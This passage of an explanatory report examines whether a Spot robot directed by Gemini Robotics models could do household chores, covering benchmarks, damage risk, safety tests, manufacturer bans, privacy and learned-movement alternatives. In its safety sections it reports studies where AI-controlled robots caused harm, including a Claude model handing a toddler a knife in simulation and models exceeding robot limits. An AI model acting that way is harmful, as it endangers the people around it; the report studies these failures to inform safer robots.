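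Astra, a much newer general model than ER 1.5, still struggled with pouring and precise placement, and it sometimes knocked things over. It also had trouble judging when a task was done, and could get stuck in a loop when the task looked complete but wasn't.

Two other teams got mixed results with general models. He and colleagues report that SenseNova, another research team, used GPT-6 Astra to attempt all 100 tasks of the 2026 challenge once each and completed 37% of them. Each task took more than 400 minutes on average, including preparation. In *RoboHarness* (2026), a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, attempted ten tasks from the 2025 challenge five times each. It had no training on the tasks, but its prompt included a procedure written by a person for each one. According to He and colleagues, its average Q was 0.445. Ross and Devraj gave Spot's model tool descriptions and a goal, and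 do not report giving it a procedure for tidying shoes.

### Physical robots and second attempts

Tests on physical robots usually cover fewer tasks. The Shanghai researchers tested their system on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storage, food preparation and tool use, with 20 trials per task. It succeeded in 57.9% of the 240 trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence. Each setting was a table with household objects on it, so the robot did not have to find its way around a home.

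The same researchers also measured how often their robot recovered from a failure. The robot made pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes, and they studied two steps in which it handles the filter. When the robot failed at one of these steps and retried with the same control program, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at the first step and 8 of 100 at the second. After the researchers added a small trained component that took the history of the failed attempt into account, it recovered in 94 of 100 trials at the first step and 82 of 100 at the second.

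This is strong evidence that simply repeating an action often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. Spot's model could try to correct itself by choosing a different point on the shoe instead of repeating the same action, but nobody has measured how often that helped.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is even closer to Spot's design. A general model directs a humanoid robot by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The paper shows the robot tidying a kitchen it had not seen before and fetching some medicine. An unfamiliar kitchen is a harder setting than a hallway the engineers know well, but two demonstrations can't establish a success rate any more than Spot's video can.

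A better test would combine unfamiliar rooms with a fixed number of attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test for a simulated humanoid. Each model practices a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A similar test for Spot would use ten unfamiliar hallways. Even if Spot succeeded in all ten, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate was above about 74%.

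### What rate is enough?

Boston Dynamics' Marco da Silva has given a threshold of somewhat over 80% for inspection alerts. If that refers to the share of alerts that are correct, up to one in five could be a false alarm. That is tolerable because an employee can quickly dismiss a false alarm by looking at the picture and seeing, for example, that the puddle is a reflection. If there were many more false alarms, employees would presumably start to ignore all alerts. The figure doesn't measure how many puddles Spot misses, and a missed puddle could do a factory far more harm than a false alarm.

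A robot that tidied the hallway once a day and succeeded 80% of the time would leave the job unfinished 73 times a year. For shoes, that may be acceptable, because someone can easily put a stray sneaker on the rack and the robot still saves work on the other days.

The calculation changes when a failure can break something. Suppose that each success saves five minutes and that an ordinary failure costs two minutes to put right. At 80%, the robot saves 3.6 minutes per run on average. Now suppose that it still succeeds 80% of the time, but in 2% of runs it knocks over something that would take five hours' wages to replace. The average result per run, in minutes, is

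0.8 × 5 − 0.18 × 2 − 0.02 × 300 = −2.36

The household would be better off without the robot, even though its success rate hasn't changed. With these numbers, the robot is worth using only if it breaks something in fewer than about one run in 83. A chore that involves glasses or hot coffee therefore needs two thresholds, one for how often the robot finishes and a much stricter one for how often it does damage.

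Most of the scores above measure only the first. In BEHAVIOR, Q depends on the conditions listed for the task, so a robot could presumably knock over a vase on its way to the shoes and still get full marks if the list didn't mention the vase. DeepMind's risotto task was a little stricter, because a quarter of its points were for doing nothing unrelated.

A robot can also do harm by doing exactly what someone asked. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. When the researchers described the same situations in text, the models almost always behaved safely, largely because they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. The researchers designed the situations to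 provoke failures, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the results show that a model's good answers about safety in a conversation are poor evidence that it will behave safely in a robot.

It takes many more runs to show that a robot rarely breaks things than to show that it has a decent success rate. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks something in fewer than one run in 83, a tester would need about 250 runs in a row without breakage. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 41 hours of tidying.

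## Could Spot do this in a real home, with people and pets?

IEEE Spectrum reported in April 2026 that Spot grips a can sideways, so any liquid left inside would spill. Spot would still have followed an instruction to throw away the cans, because the can ends up in the bin. The person who wrote the instruction would also want a dry floor, but people seldom write that down because anyone they would normally ask already knows it.

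Instructions for other chores are just as incomplete. Someone may still be drinking from a can on the table, and a shirt on the floor may have fallen off a pile of clean laundry. In both cases, Spot could follow the written instruction perfectly and still do something nobody wanted. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots directed by AI models, cites a test called PRISM that isolates the ability to infer what a person means but hasn't said. Its developers found this to be "a significant bottleneck for all model families". According to the survey, no benchmark yet measures how well real robots do what real users intend over repeated sessions. A robot that follows written instructions also needs to know whose instructions to follow.

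To prevent the spill, a model that understood the problem would also need a way to ask for an upright can. It may not have had one, because it chose the can but probably not the grip. Spot's standard carrying position may also make a spill more likely. Boston Dynamics describes it in the arm's 2025 manual as a pose with the gripper pointing toward the ground. If Spot grips an upright can from the side and then points its gripper down, the can tips 90 degrees. Once someone anticipates half-full cans, the engineers could fix this with a second carrying pose and an option in the PickUp tool.

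When IEEE Spectrum asked about such judgments, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, talked about the safety reasoning of the company's models. The generation that includes ER 1.5 has some of this ability. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a safety mechanism in which the models reason explicitly about possible violations. But the magazine found that Spot was not yet using those safety models for manipulation. The sideways can is therefore not evidence that the safety reasoning fails, nor do DeepMind's safety scores show that Spot was careful with objects in the house.

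### What a camera can't detect

An aluminum can looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty. A person can tell the difference by lifting it, because a full can weighs about a third of a kilogram more. According to IEEE Spectrum, the models had no touch or force data and relied on vision, so they would have had to guess whether a can was full from clues such as an unopened tab.

Parada says that touch and force data are scarce. AI developers can collect huge numbers of pictures and videos from the internet, but people don't usually record how hard they squeeze a cup or how a sleeve feels when it catches on a chair. Researchers mostly have to gather such data with special sensors, and a recording from one robot's hand may not suit another's. DeepMind has still improved its models in other ways, but its newest planner has no sense of touch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER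 2* (2026), the model's official data sheet, lists only text, images, video and audio as inputs.

Spot's lower-level software does deal with forces. The arm has a force limiter that helps keep the robot from losing its balance, although Boston Dynamics warns that this is not a safety function. In principle, a script could turn a force estimate into a reply that a text-reading model could use, such as "The object is heavier than an empty can," but Ross and Devraj don't mention any such reply.

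In a home, the lack of touch matters most when the gripper closes on the wrong thing. The gripper can clamp with up to 130 newtons at its tip, about the weight of a 13-kilogram object. If a cat's tail were under the shirt, a camera might not show it, and the model would receive only confirmation that Spot had picked up the object.

### DeepMind's safety tests

DeepMind tests its models' judgment about physical danger with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. Its injury questions came from a US database that collects emergency-room records of around 500,000 injuries a year from about 100 hospitals. The researchers used an AI model to turn these records into situations with safe and unsafe actions. To make the questions harder, they had a model add a detail that reversed the right answer.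 In an invented example, putting a bowl of grapes on a low table is fine unless a one-year-old is playing beside it.

A second version followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes its three parts. One presents written situations based on injury reports, and another uses generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. The third gives the model an image and a particular robot's limits, such as a maximum weight, and checks whether the model stays within them.

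The leading models of 2025 often broke a robot's limits when they had to consider those limits together with physics and a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all did so at least 30% of the time, according to a summary in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots. The models understood written descriptions of danger better than they handled video or actions.

Graesser and Xu report that ER 1.6 was substantially better than 1.5, the model in Spot's video, at following safety instructions such as "don't handle liquids" and a ban on picking up objects heavier than 20 kilograms. They give the scores only in a chart, whose axis is confusingly labeled "violation rate" even though higher is supposed to be better. According to the caption, 1.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were both very accurate in text answers, while 1.6 was better at pointing and Flash was better at drawing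 boxes around objects. The ER models improved on Flash at recognizing injury risks by 6% in text and 10% in video.

Pointing is the most relevant of these abilities for Spot, because the robot acts on what the model marks. A model may write that it shouldn't handle liquids and then mark a full glass as the next object to pick up. These tests also give the model its limits in advance, but a household rule only helps if someone has thought to write it down. The one prompt that Ross and Devraj published is about cameras and has no rule about liquids, glass or animals.

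With ER 2, in July 2026, DeepMind added tests that more closely resemble a robot's work among people. One measures how well the model detects humans nearby. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 on this test, and that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only when the area was clear. The other, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the model as an orchestrator. According to Parada, it measures how well the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. A robot that asks for help when uncertain could check whether anyone was still drinking from the can.

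The demonstration with Spot had little like this. ER 2 can watch continuous video, but the model in the house probably received a still picture only when it requested one. If a child had walked in while the gripper was closing, the model would have received no new image until the grasp was over. None of its five actions stops a movement that has already begun.

Even a model that watches all the time may react too late. Suppose that a child runs toward Spot's side at 2 meters per second and that the model needs one second to notice and send a stop command. Boston Dynamics gives up to 0.2 seconds as the robot's own response time and tells operators to assume that a stop can take up 2 meters to either side. The child would have to be

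2 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 = 4.4 meters

away at the start to be sure of staying clear, which is more than many living rooms allow. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* names exactly this, timing from start to finish on a physical robot, as something that current safety tests leave out.

On its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated system is one that engineers have shown to fail very rarely, such as the light curtain that stops a factory press when a hand crosses it. In the data sheet for ER 2, Google DeepMind also forbids safety-critical uses, including settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. This ban seems to cover a 40-kilogram robot working around a toddler.

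The danger remains with newer general models. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six of them control robot arms in situations with built-in hazards and recorded actual or potential harm in 9% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and setting.

### Boston Dynamics' own rules

A customer who copied the video at home would break Boston Dynamics' rules. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (December 2025) states that Spot is not meant for homes, or for places where children or anyone else unaware of its dangers would be nearby, "except as the documentation provides". The arm's manual provides no such exception. The March 2025 version, apparently still the latest, explicitly prohibits "use in home environments", along with personal care and use without a risk assessment. It says the arm is intended for professional work in industrial, restricted or controlled environments.

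Breaking Boston Dynamics' ban on "unstructured use" in the home voids the warranty and automatically ends the software license, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. The contract's usual cap on liability doesn't protect a customer who breaks the ban. For rented robots, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) contains the same ban and allows only adequately trained people to use Spot. Neither contract defines "unstructured", which may leave room for a supervised trial of a Spot without an arm.

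Boston Dynamics' rules for Spot apply to its customers, so the video doesn't show the company breaking them. With trained staff and a cleared set, the company could treat a house as a controlled environment. Given the manual's requirements, a family could not easily do the same.

| In the manual for the arm | In an ordinary home |
|---|---|
| At least 3 meters of clearance on every side before operation | A free space more than 7 meters long and 6 meters wide, far larger than a hallway |
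| Spot avoids obstacles with its body and legs, but not with its arm | The arm could hit a lamp or a person while the body keeps a safe distance |
| No physical interaction with people | Someone may reach for the same shoe |
| Nobody should stand at the robot's sides during operation | Children and guests would have to know this |
| Nobody should try to steady the robot when it loses its balance | Many people would grab it by reflex |
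| Encounters with bystanders on automatic routes are very brief | The family may be in the room for the whole chore |

The last row may be the most important. Much of the manual's reassurance about accidents depends on people being near Spot only occasionally, on regular routes and with some experience of mobile robots. The same robot can be acceptably safe in a factory where a worker passes it twice a day and much less safe in a kitchen where someone is always within reach. The manual also says that a person's age and body size can affect how serious a collision is.

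Spot can also be dangerous when it stops. An emergency stop cuts power to all the motors, so the body sinks and the arm collapses from wherever it is. Boston Dynamics chose this design because a stiff arm could do more damage in a fall. If the emergency stop happens on stairs or a slope, Spot may tip over. In its sales terms, the company has customers acknowledge that a balancing robot may occasionally fall and that such falls are not defects.

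Emesent, a partner company whose mapping equipment Spot can carry, is also cautious. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety* requires everyone to stay at least 2 meters away from Spot when it carries this equipment. The conditions to avoid include children on site, untrained people, confined spaces, glass, and objects less than 30 centimeters high, and most homes have several of these.

### Dogs and other pets

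The arm's manual defines a bystander as a person and barely mentions animals, apart from a ban on transporting them. Leading a dog on a leash isn't transport in the usual sense, so the manual doesn't cover the walk in the video. The walk is also the scene that the engineers don't explain.

The manual's general warnings still apply when Spot holds a leash. Boston Dynamics says that forces on the arm affect the whole robot's balance, and that Spot may make large movements to compensate. A large dog can pull with more force than the weight of the 5-kilogram load the arm can hold continuously. If the dog jerked the leash out of the gripper, the sudden release could make Spot move to recover its balance, and possibly fall, while the dog was within a leash's length.

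A small pet could be harder for Spot to avoid than a person. A cat asleep on a rug is well under the 30 centimeters in Emesent's guidance. Spot's front cameras might show the cat, but the model would have to process an image at the right moment and respond by making Spot wait. Unlike adults, pets also can't learn safety rules such as staying away from the gripper, so a dog may well go for a shoe that Spot is holding.

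### Weight, price and battery

With its arm and battery, Spot weighs 40.5 kilograms, and Boston Dynamics instructs two people to lift it by its handles. That would be awkward for someone living alone if the robot shut down in front of the bathroom door. The 90-minute battery life is less of a problem because Spot could do several short chores before recharging.

Stairs may restrict Spot to one floor. The stair specification in iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot* is for steps 17.8 centimeters high and 25 to 28 centimeters deep. The model building code for US houses allows steps up to 19.7 centimeters high, so a legal staircase can be steeper than the specified one.

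Boston Dynamics quotes a price for each order. When it opened general sales in the United States in June 2020, the basic robot cost $74,500 without the arm, and a current quotation with the arm could differ considerably. Even the old price is hard to justify for housework. A robot that saves 3.6 minutes a day, as in the earlier example of tidying shoes, saves about 110 hours in five years, which works out to roughly $680 per hour saved. With six such chores a day, the cost falls to about $113 per hour. Both figures exclude the arm, repairs and electricity.

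In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Boston Dynamics classifies Spot's arm as "partly completed machinery", so the customer must also assess whether the finished application meets the legal requirements before using it. This is a normal job for a factory's safety engineer, but not for someone who wants help with household chores.

### Pictures of the house

Spot has to photograph the home to tidy it. In the reconstructed shoe chore, it takes two pictures per shoe and one at the end to check the floor. That makes seven for three shoes, not counting any picture of the whiteboard. Google supplies its embodied reasoning models to developers through an online service, so each picture presumably went to a Google server. A picture taken to find a sneaker can also show a child, a letter on the table or the lock on the front door. The terms of the service the developer uses determine what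 Google may do with that picture.

Boston Dynamics can separately receive pictures if the owner chooses to send it service logs. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated in January 2026, these logs contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound, unless the owner has disabled image logging. The company advises customers to send only what they are comfortable having its engineers see or hear. When Spot is online, it also automatically sends performance metrics, which record how far it has walked, how often it has fallen and how the points on its maps connect, but contain no images or audio. Owners of the Enterprise version can turn this off, but owners of the Explorer version can't.

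According to the notice, Boston Dynamics deletes service logs six months after upload if it no longer needs them for a repair or for improving the product. But in its sales terms, the company reserves the right to keep "Robot Technical Data" indefinitely, which it defines to include images and the geometry of the robot's surroundings. That definition seems to cover a floor plan and pictures of a living room.

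According to the Boston Dynamics notice, Spot itself doesn't need the internet, so an owner could use its ordinary functions without sending pictures anywhere. But the chores depend on a planner that runs elsewhere, so Spot couldn't do them without a connection.

AIVI-Learning customers have less choice, because they must share their data to use the service. A factory can weigh that against better puddle detection and keep the robot out of sensitive rooms. If the company offered a household service on the same condition, one person could accept it for everybody who lives in or visits the house. The company would also need pictures of real homes to make the robot better at housework.

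## Is calling ready-made skills the way to build a household robot?

Calling ready-made skills suits a robot that moves objects from one place to another, but not one that has to fold laundry. In the video, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 chose among skills that Boston Dynamics had already built. The main alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which learns the movements themselves, so nobody has to write a grasping program. It typically learns from recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control, and DeepMind also used videos and simulations to train its 2026 models. When controlling a robot, a VLA outputs a short stretch of movement, then takes in new images and continues.

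A robot can combine the two designs, with one model planning the chore and a VLA moving the arms. DeepMind has done this since 2025.

### A shoe, a shirt and a leash

For picking up a shoe, Spot's existing skills are probably the better choice. The model marks a point on the shoe, Spot's software works out the grasp, and nobody has to collect examples of shoes. But the model receives no new information until the grasp is over. If the sneaker slips and Spot's software doesn't correct the grip, the model can only start again after the grasp has failed. A VLA gets new images throughout the movement and can adjust its grip partway through, provided that its training prepared it for something similar. That would help with a floppy slipper, but matching Spot's existing grasping command would take a lot of training and testing.

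A crumpled shirt is harder, depending on the chore. In the video, Spot only had to get clothes into a basket, so it could grab any fold of fabric. If the whiteboard had said "fold the shirts", a programmer would have had to write a Fold tool that could find the collar and sleeves in a heap that looks different every time, then plan movements for fabric that changes shape as soon as the gripper pulls on it. A VLA can learn from examples how to handle such a heap, but DeepMind's newest one succeeds at folding trousers only 40% of the time.

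The existing skills could cover the start of a dog walk, with PickUp for the leash and GoTo for the route, but neither responds to the dog. Ordinary code may be the best way to add a response, because the rule is fairly simple (slow down when the pull gets stronger, and let go before the robot falls) and has to work within a fraction of a second. A VLA could in principle learn to give way from recordings of people remotely controlling the robot as it walks a dog, but a camera shows whether a leash is tight much better than it shows how hard the dog is pulling. DeepMind does not appear to have published any result with a leash or an animal. The nearest task in its tests is untying a ribbon bow.

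### What ready-made skills offer, and where they stop

Engineers can trace a mistake more easily when a robot uses separate skills. If Spot came back from the front door without a shoe, they could check the log of tool calls to see whether the model had marked the doormat instead, or had marked the shoe and the gripper had missed it. A VLA turns pictures into movement in one step, so an engineer has to work out from the recording whether it got the object, the distance or the grip wrong.

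The skills also save time at the start. Boston Dynamics engineers Ross and Devraj call models like Gemini Robotics "force multipliers" for developers who already use Spot's software kit, because they can write instructions in English instead of detailed task logic. The engineers mention that researchers at Meta have used Spot to test whether an AI system could find and fetch objects it had never seen. Spot's grasping command suits this kind of work because it needs a point in a picture, not the object's name.

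A team can also replace the planner and keep the rest of the system. Google released versions 1.5, 1.6 and 2 of its embodied reasoning model within about ten months and has already shut down 1.6, so a robot that worked with only one version would soon have been useless. The tools don't depend on the version, and they could work with another company's model too. The team would need to retest the prompts, though, because small changes in wording noticeably affected version 1.5.

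Limited access to Google's VLA is also a practical reason to call ready-made skills. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) made its planner available to developers in general but its VLA only to selected partners. Parada describes much the same arrangement for the July 2026 models. Developers who aren't partners can have Google's planner call ready-made skills, but they have to get a VLA from somewhere else.

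The most serious objection is that the robot can do nothing outside its list of tools. Some tools would be easy to add, such as one for opening doors. But Spot's API has no command for folding a shirt, so even a better planner could not make the robot fold one.

This design also gives the model only coarse control over grasping. A single point specifies which can to pick up but not that it should stay upright. Engineers could add options for the angle, grip and force, but the model could set each of those incorrectly too.

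The model could instead use simpler tools that it can combine in more ways. Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra such tools in the BEHAVIOR simulation, and it did much better than their learned program on the tasks they had chosen for it. But it was slow. A model that plans each gripper movement makes many more decisions than one that calls PickUp.

### Spot fetches a snack

Google has worked more directly on the pauses than on any other drawback. In its July 2026 demonstration, a person asks for something in ordinary language and Spot fetches a popcorn snack. Hansen and Xu explain that Gemini Robotics ER 2 does this by calling Spot's commands for navigation and arm movement, so the design is the same as in the chores video. The biggest change is in how the model and the robot communicate.

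Version 1.5 apparently received a picture only when it requested one. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the developer guide to the new interface, describes a connection that stays open for the whole task. The developer's program sends pictures, sound and text through it as they arrive, and the model returns text and tool calls. Google suggests making speech a tool too, so that the model can ask a person a question the same way it moves an arm. The model doesn't output sound, so separate software reads its text aloud.

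A new picture doesn't prompt the model to respond. The guide's solution is a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest picture every second, along with a short text asking the model to check on the task. In Google's sample code, the model has three possible responses during a task:

- If the current step is going well, it sends an acknowledgment and the robot carries on.
- If the step is complete, it sends the next instruction.
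- If the whole goal has been achieved, it resets the robot and informs the user.

The interface accepts at most one picture per second. That is enough for the model to detect a shoe that has fallen on the floor, but much less adequate for following a dog, which can change direction several times between pictures.

Google also requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", which makes the model wait for the robot to finish before choosing the next step. Otherwise, the model might send Spot to the shoe rack while the gripper is still closing. The heartbeat can continue during the action, so the model can still check, for example, whether a grasp is secure.

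Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 can think about what comes next while the robot is moving, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. This is compatible with blocking if the model reasons during a movement but holds its next command until the movement ends. It isn't fully clear from the published descriptions how much of the next decision the model can prepare in that time.

The shoe chore gives a rough upper limit on the time that choosing calls in advance could save. In the earlier reconstruction, four shoes took 24 calls, so Spot stood still for two minutes, assuming the model took five seconds per call. Sixteen of those calls were GoTo or TakePicture, which the model could mostly choose in advance because Spot will nearly always go to the rack after picking up a shoe. The other eight were PickUp and PutDown, which require a point in a new picture. If the model prepared all 16 while Spot was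 moving, the pauses would shrink to 40 seconds, and a faster model might shorten them further.

One risk of planning ahead is that the scene may change before the robot acts. Agentpedia, an independent guide for developers, recommends labeling each planned command with the time of the picture it was based on, and canceling the command if something unexpected happens. For instance, if the shoe slips out of the gripper, the program should cancel the planned walk to the rack.

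According to Agentpedia, the code Google published for the snack demonstration uses a server to pass messages between ER 2 and an adapter, which translates the model's calls into commands for a particular robot. One adapter is for Spot, one is for a small device called Tinybot, and one lets a person carry out the instructions. Developers can therefore examine how ER 2 connects to Spot and try it without owning the robot.

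### How far learned movements have come

DeepMind's VLAs improved quickly in 2026. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body and worked at a table. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controls the whole body. It runs on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, a robotics company that works with DeepMind. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and places it in the bin. The task is similar to putting a shoe on a rack, but here a learned model also controls the walking and bending, which conventional software controls on Spot.

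*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported results for seven of them in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Success rate of the earlier model | Success rate of Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
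| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping trash into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Spot's five actions would not be enough for any of these tasks, except perhaps moving the mug. The earlier model failed completely at five of the seven, so those five are probably among the tasks that improved most. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, depending on the type of task. A rise from 40% to 60%, for example, would count as 50%.

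The table also shows why learned movements are hard to predict. A model that never failed with tongs and pastries failed more than half the time at folding trousers. Nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, so each new chore needs its own test.

DeepMind has tried to make the robot's movements safer by adjusting them as it works, to steer it around hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. The outlet doesn't give the rates themselves, so the remaining risk is unclear.

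Fine work with fingers was the weakest area in July. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's analysis of DeepMind's figures, gives a success rate of 89.6% for a two-fingered gripper at inserting objects precisely, but only 40% for a five-fingered hand at sealing a ziplock bag. It also quotes DeepMind as saying that work with several fingers "remains challenging". The tasks are different, so the figures don't prove that a gripper is better than a hand, but they do suggest that Spot's two-jawed gripper isn't the main thing keeping it from being useful at home. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also called the robots slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, and Parada agreed that they needed to move faster. DeepMind says version 2.5 completes tasks 20% to 30% faster.

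On its product page, Google DeepMind now credits its new model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, with "human-level dexterity". That may be fair for the task with the tongs, but the model folded only two pairs of trousers in five, far fewer than an adult would be expected to manage.

The need for robot data is shrinking but hasn't gone away. Parada reports that a smaller VLA, which runs on the robot, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Learning many different chores can take far more. Teams in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, for example, received 20,000 demonstrations. For version 2.5, DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to turn pictures of real scenes into thousands of simulated practice runs and to identify possible causes of a robot's failures from videos.

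Other companies' learned systems have similar limits. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in about a quarter of the Shanghai researchers' tabletop trials, which is too low for a robot that has to work unaided. The researchers ran the comparison to evaluate their own system, so π0.5 might have done better if its developers had prepared it.

### A planner that directs a learned model

When the two designs work together, the planner sends the VLA each step as a sentence and monitors the robot to determine when to send the next one. In DeepMind's 2025 tests, this combination got much further through long chores than the VLA alone.

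The strongest recent result comes from a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, described in Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers, with a success rate of 96%. An ER model kept track of the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training had brought large gains, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

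DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% is based on or how long the task took, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It is also unclear whether one success means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket and nobody corrects mistakes, a container of 20 would be right only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). A home would be harder, because a factory can supply the same brackets in the same bin every day, while a family leaves different things on the floor.

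Such a combination could keep much of the Spot system, including the written goal, the planner and the exchange of calls and replies, with a newer model replacing version 1.5. It could also keep GoTo, since Hansen and Xu list navigation commands alongside VLAs as tools that ER 2 can call. A learned model has no obvious advantage over a recorded map for getting to the front door.

If the program sent a picture every second, TakePicture would be mostly unnecessary. Someone would still have to choose the camera, so the engineers' advice about the low front cameras would remain useful.

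PickUp and PutDown would change the most. A VLA could replace both with a single tool that accepts a sentence, such as "hang the shirt on the hook". Alternatively, the engineers could keep the old tools for shoes and cans and use the VLA only for fabric and other difficult objects. The planner would then have to choose between two ways of grasping, and its prompt would need to explain when to use each.

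Replacing PickUp entirely would make it harder to tell when a grasp is finished. Spot's grasping command ends with a definite success or failure, whereas a VLA may keep moving until the planner sends another instruction. The planner would then have to judge from pictures whether the step was finished, which ER 2 still often gets wrong. Agentpedia advises developers not to rely on such a judgment alone when a mistake would matter, and to confirm it with a sensor if possible. So the script that checks whether Spot's hand is full would be worth keeping even if a VLA did all the grasping.

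Spot itself may be the main obstacle. DeepMind's figure of fewer than 200 examples is for robots with two arms, while Spot has one arm on a body that shifts its balance whenever the arm moves. DeepMind does not appear to have published results for a VLA controlling Spot, so somebody would probably have to record the first demonstrations. Spot could also use its existing skills to collect the shirts and carry them to a two-armed robot for folding. ER 2 can coordinate several robots, and Hansen and Xu describe Apollo 2 working with a two-armed Franka.
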